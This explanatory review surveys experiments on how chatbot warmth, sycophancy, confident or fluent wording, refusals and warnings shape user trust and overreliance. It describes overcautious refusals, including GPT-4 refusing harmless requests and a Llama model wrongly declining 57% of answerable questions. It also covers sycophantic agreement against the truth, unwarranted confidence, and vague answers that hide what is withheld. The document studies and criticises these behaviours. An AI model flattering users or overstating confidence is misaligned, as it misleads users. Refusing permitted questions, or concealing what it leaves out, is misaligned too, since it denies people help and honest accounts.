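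Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth increased trust only between the minimal and medium levels, with no detectable gain beyond that. This may help explain why other experiments have found that warmth has so little effect on trust. Participants in both experiments by Yazan's team rated even the neutral chatbot above the midpoint for warmth. If ordinary chatbots are already past the point where warmth matters most, adding emojis will make little difference to trust, but an unusually cold chatbot might be trusted less.

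The experiment also suggests how a chatbot's warmth could lead people to believe its answers. Participants rated the warmest chatbots 0.4 points more competent than the coldest, so liking a chatbot's manner seems to have somewhat raised their opinion of its ability. The effect was larger in the other direction, as participants rated the most competent chatbots almost 0.9 points warmer than the least competent.

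For the remaining participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied the chatbot's cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. A chatbot that understands what someone is asking may give them a more useful answer, so the extra trust could be partly deserved. Appearing to share the person's feelings is less likely to make the answer more useful.

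The same difficulty applies to competence, because the model composed its replies live and may well have given worse answers when told to show minimal competence. Participants who trusted it less could have been judging it correctly. The instructions for warmth had a different flaw, because they listed trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm speaker. The researchers also measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", and did not record whether participants accepted anything false. Their results therefore show which impressions go with trust, but not whether the trust was misplaced.

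The quiz study by Yazan and colleagues cites *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though it gave them worse guidance. Extroversion is not quite the same as warmth, but this result comes closer to showing unearned trust than a higher rating alone would.

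### Flattery and agreement

Chatbots can also please people by flattering them and agreeing with them even at the expense of the truth, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy can involve content as well as tone. Praise such as "what a thoughtful question" changes only the tone of a reply, but telling users they are right makes a claim that may be false.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to separate the effects of tone and agreement on trust. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept to a balanced view. Participants trusted the neutral chatbot more when it moved towards their opinion, but trusted the complimentary one less when it did so, apparently because compliments combined with agreement seemed inauthentic.

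One reason may be that open flattery makes people suspicious. Praise combined with agreement can look like a strategy, whereas a neutral chatbot that changes its view may seem to have been convinced. Sun and Wang warn that agreement without flattery could lead people to trust a model beyond its capabilities. Their experiment doesn't establish this, since it measured trust on a topic where reasonable people disagree. But it does suggest that the most openly flattering chatbot may not be the one people overtrust most.

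Agreement can raise people's opinion of a model's ability as well as its character. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when a model sides with them in personal conflicts. Participants expressed more "performance trust" (confidence in the model's capability and reliability) and more "moral trust" (belief in its integrity) when the model was sycophantic, though the effects were modest. Telling people they were right to quarrel with a friend gives them no reason to think the model more capable, so the added performance trust may well be unearned.

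The same researchers looked at friendliness separately, using phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". A friendly style did not change how participants judged the conflict, but it somewhat influenced how they saw the model. Similarly, warmth slightly improved impressions of a chatbot in the experiment by Kadambi's team. Taking people's side seems to change what they think about the issue more than sounding friendly does.

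However, more sycophancy does not always bring more trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions had instructions to be mildly or strongly supportive, and the fourth had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written.

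Participants rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and as less respectful and satisfying than all the others. But they did not trust the sycophantic versions any more than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough. On a test of whether models echo users' stated opinions, the ordinary version agreed with users 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. Comparisons with an ordinary chatbot may therefore understate how much agreement increases trust.

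Naveed and Fain also tested the versions with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. People had therefore given their lowest ratings to the version that was most reliable under pressure. This doesn't show that they preferred inaccuracy, because they never saw the test results, and their own conversations were about opinions and emails, where they would rarely have seen the model resist false claims. They may have rated the objective version lower because it disagreed with them, without judging how often it was right.

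Participants' behavior varied less between versions than their ratings did. The version did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were, although those who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions. Other work has found larger effects. Naveed and Fain cite research by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and a study by Bo and colleagues, in which sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. The last result comes closest to overreliance because it involves false beliefs, but the users already held those beliefs, so it doesn't show that people accept new mistakes because a chatbot is polite.

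### The experiments compared

Only the two quiz experiments in the table counted how often people accepted wrong answers. The others measured trust, persuasion or changes of opinion, which don't show whether people relied too much on the chatbot.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Was the content fixed? | Effect on trust ratings | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
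| Pak and colleagues | Politeness markers | Mostly, but some polite wording may have expressed doubt | No significant difference | Lower with politeness: 0.25 to 0.20 as reported, probably 83% to 67% of wrong answers |
| Yazan and colleagues (quiz) | Praise, emojis and friendly wording | Yes, for the initial answers | Not measured for this chatbot | Higher with warmth (log-odds 0.72, p = .030), with a similar estimate for right answers |
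| Yazan and colleagues (flood budget) | Warmth and tailoring | Same arguments, worded live | No significant difference | Not measurable, as the task had no correct answer |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth and competence, or two kinds of empathy | No | Large rise with competence, small rises with warmth and cognitive empathy, none detected with affective empathy | Not measured |
| Sun and Wang | Compliments and agreement | No | Agreement raised trust in a neutral chatbot and lowered it in a complimentary one | Not measured |
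| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophancy | No | Modest rises in performance trust and moral trust | Not measured |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first, ordinary and sycophantic versions | No | Lower for accuracy-first than for ordinary; no difference between ordinary and sycophantic | Not measured |

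## Does a confident, authoritative or fluent style raise trust by itself?

Confident wording affects people's reliance on chatbots more consistently than warmth does, mainly because people rely much less on answers that express doubt, such as those that begin "I'm not sure". Adding "I'm certain" to a plain statement doesn't seem to increase reliance. Longer explanations also make people more confident that an answer is right. The evidence on fluent prose is weaker because chatbot experiments have rarely varied fluency alone.

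### Why listeners use confidence as a cue

People usually answer straight away when they know something and tend to hedge when they are guessing, so it makes sense for a listener who can't check the answer to give a confident speaker more weight, at least until that speaker turns out to be confidently wrong. Listeners also learn what particular speakers mean by their words. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Schuster and Degen in which people quickly adjusted the probabilities they attached to another person's expressions of uncertainty.

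People can catch an overconfident speaker only if they learn the right answer, and chatbot users often don't. Post-training can also teach a model to sound confident whether or not it has a good answer. Even when users notice that a system is overconfident, the effects can last. Zhou and colleagues cite two experiments in which users kept making poor decisions about when to rely on such a system after its stated confidence had become accurate.

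### A game that hides the answer

Zhou and colleagues designed a trivia game to measure how much people rely on phrases that express certainty or doubt. Players see a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They must rely on the hidden answer or say they will look it up later. They gain points for relying on a right answer, lose points for relying on a wrong one, and score zero for looking it up. The phrases were among those that nine language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, produced most often. The researchers ran three experiments with 50 people each.

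One experiment compared two agents on the same 30 geography questions. Both used moderate phrases ("I think it's..."), but the first also used strong ones ("I'm certain it's...") and the second also used weak ones ("It could be..."). The table shows how often players relied on each kind of phrase.

| Phrase | Usually confident agent | Usually hesitant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95.2% | Not used |
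| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weak | Not used | 9.6% |

Players relied on a moderate phrase slightly more when it came from the hesitant agent (54%, compared with 49% for the confident agent, according to the paper's text). This makes sense if players were comparing each phrase with the agent's usual manner. "I think it's..." suggests doubt when the agent is normally certain, but relative confidence when it is normally unsure. Overall, players preferred the confident agent. They rated its competence at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the hesitant one, and 74% wanted to work with it again, compared with 40%.

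Zhou and colleagues report a p-value below .001 for the five-point gap, but the gap is less certain than that. Their test appears to treat 1,000 computer-generated resamples of each agent's data as separate observations, which makes almost any difference statistically significant. Correcting for this gives a p-value of about .05. The differences between strong, moderate and weak phrases are far too large for the correction to matter.

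The game measures well how people interpret each phrase, but the 95% figure doesn't measure overreliance, because the players never saw an answer that could be wrong. They had almost nothing to go on except the phrase and their own knowledge, so the game probably exaggerates how much wording matters when people can read the whole answer. In an earlier version of the game, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), small changes in moderately confident wording made a considerable difference. Players relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 96% for "I am certain it's" and 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

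People also rely on model answers that don't claim certainty. Zhou and colleagues left out plain statements such as "The answer is..." because earlier players had nearly always relied on them. Most chatbots state their answers this way unless asked for their confidence, so users may already rely on them as much as they would if the wording were confident.

### Greetings and subject matter

Another of the experiments compared an agent that began half its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!", with an agent that never did. Greetings raised perceived warmth by 33% and perceived competence by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%. Even that example, the most effective greeting, raised reliance by less than 3%.

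The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, saying that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how much more or less competent they found the greeting agent than the other one, then compared reliance between the groups, so this figure is not the effect of the greeting. Perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, compared with 7% for warmth and 6% for how human the agent seemed. But players gave these ratings after the game, so relying on an agent more may have led them to rate it more highly. Something else about the players may also have affected both their reliance and their ratings.

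The third experiment varied the subject. Players relied on strong phrases 90% of the time in college mathematics and 83% in law, and on weak phrases 15% and 7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect computers to be good at calculation and expect the same of language models. How much people rely on the same words can therefore depend on what they already believe about machines.

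### Confident mistakes in several languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the game to estimate how often people would accept a model's confident mistakes. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw 30 questions in each language. Separately, the researchers had three models answer thousands of multiple-choice exam questions and express their confidence in words. They then combined the two sets of results:

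overreliance risk = reliance on confident phrases × share of confident answers that are wrong

Participants relied on confident phrases 66.34% of the time in English and 78.91% in Japanese, or about 1.2 times as often. Confident answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were wrong 11.26% of the time in English and 14.85% in Japanese, or about 1.3 times as often. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated risk of 7.47% in English and 11.72% in Japanese, which is about 1.6 times as high. The model's errors therefore contributed slightly more to the difference than the participants' reliance did.

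The formula assumes that people would rely on a confident wrong answer as often as on a confident right one. That holds in a game that hides the answers, but someone who can read them may notice some mistakes. The two numbers also come from different tasks: participants played a geography game, while the models answered exam questions in subjects such as law and mathematics. The result is a risk per confident answer, so it doesn't reflect how often a model sounds confident. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's epistemic markers were weak, compared with 4% in English. A Japanese speaker would therefore see fewer confident answers, although participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese.

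English speakers in Rathi and colleagues' study relied on confident phrases 66% of the time, far less than the 95% in the original game. The study used different phrases and bilingual participants, and included plain statements alongside the markers, but it isn't clear which of these differences lowered the rate. The original figure is a poor guide to how strongly people rely on confident phrases in general. In both studies, participants relied on plain statements even more than on confident phrases.

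### What happens when the answer is visible

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested expressions of doubt in full answers that people could read and check. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine and adapted from responses Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

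The control group saw plain answers. In the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The information was otherwise identical, and participants could follow the links or search the web.

First-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% in the control group to 74.8%, and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General doubt had smaller, non-significant effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy). Participants without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%. This is unsurprising, since the AI was wrong half the time and almost everyone without it searched the web.

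Kim and colleagues also analyzed right and wrong AI answers separately. Because the questions had only two possible answers, participants who got a question wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Acceptance rates, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) can therefore be calculated from the estimates of participants' accuracy.

| Group and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
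|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answers | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, doubtful answers | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| General group, plain answers | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| General group, doubtful answers | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

In both groups, doubt made participants less willing to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The fall in d′ in the general group could be due to chance. Doubt could hardly have improved participants' judgment, because the researchers added it at random and it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Accuracy still rose because participants had been accepting far too many answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same random doubt could make people less accurate.

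First-person doubt may also have made participants warier of the plain answers. They accepted 56% of the plain wrong answers, compared with 67% in the control group, which saw no doubt. General doubt had no such effect on plain answers. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so this experiment is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

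Expressions of doubt barely changed how trustworthy participants rated the system. Ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity averaged 3.90 out of 5 in the control group and 3.86 in the first-person group. But the first-person group was less willing to use the system, and one participant in it complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". Developers who want people to keep using a chatbot therefore have some reason to keep it from expressing doubt, even where doubt would help users avoid mistakes.

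More confidence doesn't always bring more trust. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium amount of uncertainty. That experiment used a different task from Kim's, so it doesn't contradict Kim's results.

### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the confidence and length of models' explanations. Across several experiments, 301 people each saw 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were only 50% to 63% accurate, because they are old and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence.

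Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this ability as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

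The researchers then had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Participants' estimates rose with each level of confidence and with length, although longer explanations did not help participants identify the right answers (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies).

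Longer replies also gave more reasons, so length may not be the only cause of the added belief. Participants could sensibly have treated those reasons as evidence that the model understood the question, but the added belief was still unjustified because the extra material didn't improve their judgment.

A smaller, more recent experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanation raised their confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The result bears only indirectly on trust in the model's answers, because participants predicted those answers rather than judging whether they were correct.

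Explanations can also persuade people more than bare confidence does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested both conversations with an AI assistant and fixed hints such as "The correct answer is: A". The hints expressed no doubt, but the AI conversations were substantially more persuasive. They were also more persuasive than conversations with human advisers. On average, advisers were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but only when participants had been confident in their original answer. Participants who were unsure, and so had the most reason to ask for advice, seem to have had little protection against a good argument for a wrong answer.

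### Does easy reading make an answer seem true?

"Processing fluency" is psychologists' term for how easy information feels to take in. People tend to judge statements that are easier to process as truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read, and people more often judged the easily read ones to be true. The color of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so this is a clear case of presentation alone affecting belief.

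Unlike readable colors, good prose used to be some evidence of a careful writer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out that language models now make such prose almost effortless to produce, whether the content is true or false.

In the same paper's experiment, 81 people gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .43). Participants therefore failed to tell the two apart, but this doesn't show that fluency fooled them. The experiment compared false text with true text, and people might have done just as badly with clumsy prose. Testing whether fluency mattered would require showing people the same false claims in fluent and awkward versions.

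The same problem affects a widely discussed study of programmers, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023). It examined answers from the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. It found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, though models have since become far better at programming, so that rate is out of date. Twelve programmers then judged pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They failed to recognize ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they could run the code and search online.

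When the researchers asked the 12 participants to explain their mistakes, seven said the explanations had seemed logical, insightful and easy to read, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language. These are self-reports, and the researchers didn't compare polished wrong answers with roughly written wrong ones. Despite ChatGPT's polish, the programmers rated the human answers as more correct overall (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and preferred them 65% of the time. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

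Kabir and colleagues also compared the language of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers. ChatGPT's answers were more formal and contained more words that suggest status and confidence, with phrases such as "this will certainly fix it". The human answers used more words about risk and more often included warnings about side effects, so a confident style and safety advice don't always go together.

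### Voices, "I" and citations

A chatbot can also sound more authoritative by speaking aloud, or more personal by calling itself "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested both with 2,165 US adults. Participants asked what appeared to be a language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the replies, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice. The replies began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and were otherwise identical.

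People who heard the voice rated the replies as more accurate, although the voice added no information. The word "I" had no general effect, but it raised accuracy ratings for replies about medication and lowered them for replies about careers. The researchers speculate that it made medical replies sound expert and career advice sound like opinion. Neither feature changed how trustworthy people found the system overall, so a single question about trust would have missed the voice's effect on perceived accuracy. The voice did not significantly change whether people said they would check the replies elsewhere, and the experiment didn't measure whether they acted on them.

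Citations also signal authority, but they are harder to judge because they can provide real evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they support an answer only weakly. The paper adds that these experiments test one cue at a time, while people in real conversations see many at once. Chat records don't resolve this problem because they show what users typed next but little about what they believed or did.

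### When confidence deserves trust

If a model sounds surer when it is more likely to be right, its confidence should raise trust. The results Rathi and colleagues report for English exam questions let readers check whether three models from 2024 do this.

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when it sounded confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% |

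When GPT-4o used a confident phrase, the chance of a mistake fell from about one in five to one in nine. For the two Llama models, made by Meta, a confident phrase made almost no difference. "I'm certain" reads the same from all three models, so to tell how much it means, a user would have to know how accurate each model had been when it used the phrase.

To test what would happen if wording did match a model's internal probabilities, Steyvers and colleagues selected, from responses they had already collected, those in which the explanation was doubtful when the probability was low, moderate when it was medium, and confident when it was high. With these responses, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Kim's study, where doubt was expressed at random, it had only made people more cautious.

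However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. They could tell when the model was probably wrong but didn't know the right answer themselves. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert. The test was also a simulation, since the confident and doubtful wording participants saw had no consistent relation to the probabilities. People who used a well-matched system for weeks might learn to rely on its wording more than these participants did.

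Asking a model how sure it is may not be enough to produce such a match. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states the problem in its title, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives an example from a small open model. Asked for the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden, the model wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced wrong answers like this and measured the change in the model's stated confidence. Substituting another plausible but wrong answer, such as "priest", had a similar effect to substituting the right one. The model's stated confidence seemed to depend on which answer it had committed to and hardly at all on whether that answer was true. It is sensible for a user to trust "I'm certain" more than "I think", but with a model like this the difference in wording carries little information about whether the answer is correct.

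## Do refusals and warnings make the remaining answers look more accurate?

A chatbot that hedges or declines some questions may seem more reliable when it does give a straight answer. OpenAI raised this concern in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), writing that GPT-4's tendency to hedge "may inadvertently foster overreliance" because users come to trust the model's cautious approach. The company attributed the idea to "some of our early studies" but did not describe them or give any data, so the remark is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

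OpenAI also worried that users might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time. An early version of GPT-4 refused harmless requests and hedged too much. OpenAI then made the model stricter about requests that broke the company's rules and more willing to answer safe ones, partly to discourage users from disregarding its refusals. Both worries could be justified, since a user might stop noticing the hedges on particular answers and still think of the chatbot as careful.

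### When is the extra trust earned?

Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 10, including 8 it would have got wrong. It then gets 78 of the remaining 90 right, or 87%. A user who knows that the model declines when it is unsure can reasonably trust its answers more than if it answered everything.

Now suppose the model declines 10 questions for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. It would have got about 8 of those right, so 72 of the remaining 90 answers are right, which is still 80%. Any extra trust is unearned. In general,

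accuracy of the remaining answers = (a − rq) / (1 − r)

where a is the share of all questions the model would get right, r is the share it declines, and q is the share of the declined questions it would have got right. Declining questions raises accuracy only if q is lower than a. It can also lower accuracy. If an overcautious model declines 10 easy questions that it would have answered correctly, only 70 of the remaining 90 answers are right, or 78%.

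Harm refusals mostly appear to be unrelated to accuracy. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse partly by having a second GPT-4 model grade its replies against a written rubric. The example rubric in OpenAI's report covers whether the reply is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content, but not whether the model knew the answer.

Refusing harmful requests can still remove some wrong answers. Testers found that GPT-4 was more likely to be vague or inaccurate when they asked for step-by-step instructions for making a radiological device or a biochemical compound. Declining such requests could raise the model's average accuracy without making its answer about leftover rice any more likely to be right. A refusal is useful evidence about that answer only if the model would also have declined the rice question when it didn't know.

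Users may not be able to tell whether "I'm unable to help with that" means that the answer is dangerous or that the model doesn't have one.

### An experiment with occasional refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge refusals lead people to think an AI's other answers are more accurate. They showed 599 US adults 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a right and a wrong answer to each question in advance, and the answers appeared on screen as if the AI were typing them.

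One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2 each, and two saw 4 each. Within each pair, one group saw only bare refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question." The other group's refusals also gave a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining answers were right. Participants rated how accurate each answer seemed, how satisfied they were with each response and how confident they thought the AI was.

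Refusals did not significantly change how accurate the other answers seemed, whether those answers were right or wrong (p = .79 for the difference between the five groups). Participants recognized that an AI was less sure when it refused, but they did not conclude that it was more selective about when to answer or more confident in the answers it gave.

Participants in this experiment were right not to trust the remaining answers more. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions regardless of what the AI might have known, so the refusals contained no information about the other answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice informative refusals. With so few questions, even well-chosen refusals would have made only a moderate difference to accuracy. If the AI had declined 2 questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen from 50% to 56%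 (9 of 16 answers), and if it had declined 4, to 64%.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Because the questions appeared in random order, participants saw some answers before their first refusal. On average, these made up a third of the answers in the groups with 2 refusals and a fifth in the groups with 4. Based on the reported spread of the ratings, the comparison between the group that saw no refusals and the other four combined also has a margin of error of up to about 0.17 points on the five-point scale.

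### Why people preferred wrong answers to refusals

Participants were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with refusals without a reason at about 1.2 on average. Adding a reason raised the average to 1.91 when there were 2 refusals but only to 1.41 when there were 4, and the second increase was not statistically significant.

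Nahar and colleagues emphasize that participants preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.50 overall, and right answers scored about 0.8 points higher than wrong ones, so wrong answers must have averaged about 3.1, just above the midpoint of the scale. Participants probably thought many of the wrong answers were at least partly right, and it is reasonable to prefer a partly right answer to none. Their preference therefore doesn't mean that they knowingly preferred false information.

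User satisfaction is a poor guide to how often a model should refuse. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who reward a model for satisfying users could teach it to guess. Refusing too often is also a problem. They cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 made up the fewest answers among those it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the answerable questions.

Participants with a stronger need for cognitive closure, or dislike of uncertainty, were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for participants with a weaker need for closure. They also rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did.

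Across all participants, refusals did not significantly change the AI's overall rating, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which people thought a system that withheld uncertain predictions was as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

These findings are limited evidence against OpenAI's hypothesis. OpenAI was concerned about hedging and about trust that develops with use, whereas Nahar and colleagues tested outright refusals in a session that typically lasted 17 minutes. Participants gave ratings but never had to decide whether to act on an answer. The AI was also wrong about half the time when it answered. People who use a more accurate chatbot for weeks might come to see an occasional refusal as a sign of good judgment. The trivia game by Zhou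 and colleagues offers a slight hint of this, since players relied on "I think it's..." a little more when it came from the hesitant agent than from a confident one.

### Do harm refusals make a chatbot seem principled?

Refusing a request as harmful could also raise trust by making the chatbot seem principled, which might lead users to think better of its answers in general. But people often dislike such refusals and may not consider them ethical.

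In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to five kinds of response. Each of 480 participants read eight requests, such as how vaccines work or which classic jokes have stood the test of time. The requests looked harmless, but participants had to imagine having either a benign or a malicious motive. For the jokes, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted book or to find material to offend people.

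Some responses answered the request in full. Others refused outright, refused with a reason, or refused and offered something safer. The researchers also tested "partial compliance", a deliberately vague answer that gave general information without saying it was leaving anything out. The table shows how much lower participants rated each of the other types than a full answer, on seven-point scales.

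| Response | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Willing to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague partial answer | −1.42 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.79 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 |

Participants rated bare refusals more than two points less ethically appropriate than full answers. The motive they were asked to imagine barely affected these ratings. This suggests that refusals are unlikely to make a chatbot seem more accurate by making it seem more ethical.

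However, refusing to explain how vaccines work is likely to seem silly whatever the user's motive. People might have more respect for a chatbot that refused to explain how to make a poison. They may also struggle to imagine being malicious and judge a refusal from that position. Zheng and colleagues did not ask how accurate or competent the chatbots seemed, so their results don't directly show whether harm refusals affect trust in other answers.

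The vague answers may pose a greater risk of overreliance than the refusals. Participants thought them more transparent than bare refusals and about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, even though these answers hid the fact that the chatbot was withholding something. Zheng and colleagues recommend vague answers because they protect safety without annoying users, but users may take a vague answer to be complete, whereas they at least know to look elsewhere after a bare refusal.

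### Does a moral machine seem more intelligent?

People seem to connect morality with ability when they read a description of an AI. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, told some of their 695 UK participants that experts had found an AI or a man named Tom to be either very low or extremely high in morality. Participants thought the more moral AI or person was more intelligent. In another experiment, 739 people imagined an AI or a person changing from very immoral to highly moral. They raised their estimates of intelligence after the change, and the increase was larger for the AI.

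These experiments compared very immoral agents with very moral ones, a much larger difference than a chatbot's safety behavior usually suggests. A pilot study in the paper's supplement is more relevant because participants started with an AI comparable to ChatGPT. Myers and Everett then described a breakthrough that made it "super moral". Ratings of its general intelligence barely changed, from 4.90 to 5.02 out of 7 (p = .10). But participants raised their rating of its intelligence compared with a human from 0.03 to 0.67 on a scale from −3 to 3.

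Morality alone may not explain even that rise, because the description also said that the breakthrough had brought "a remarkable increase in the capabilities" of the AI, which participants could have taken to include intelligence. In all these experiments, people read that an AI was moral but didn't see it refuse anything. They also rated its general intelligence, not whether a particular answer was right.

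A chatbot that avoids causing harm doesn't always seem more moral, either. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. A chatbot first talked with each participant about stress, in either a warm or a formal style. It then gave its view on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause any harm.

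Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion, such as concern for others, to the chatbot when it accepted the harm. The warm chatbot tended to seem more trustworthy when the stakes were low, but not when lives were at risk. Advising on a dilemma is different from refusing a user's request, so these results bear only indirectly on harm refusals. But they suggest that people judge a chatbot's conduct by whether it fits the situation rather than simply rewarding caution.

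### Headlines without a warning

Warnings raise the same issue as refusals. If a source marks some of its doubtful claims, people may assume the unmarked ones are accurate. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with news headlines on social media.

They began with a mathematical model of a reader who reasons correctly from what they know. The reader starts with estimates of how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how likely they are to have made a mistake. For example, suppose half of 100 headlines are true, and the reader thinks that fact-checkers have checked 40% of them without error. The fact-checkers would have put warnings on 20 false headlines, so 50 of the 80 headlines without warnings are true. The reader's belief in each of those 80 should therefore rise from 50% to 63%.

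The same reasoning makes it sensible to trust a model more when it declines the questions it would get wrong. This reasoning no longer applies if fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they have checked. In the example, 20 true headlines would get a "true" label, leaving 60 unmarked headlines, half of them true. The reader's belief that an unmarked headline is true would then stay at 50%.

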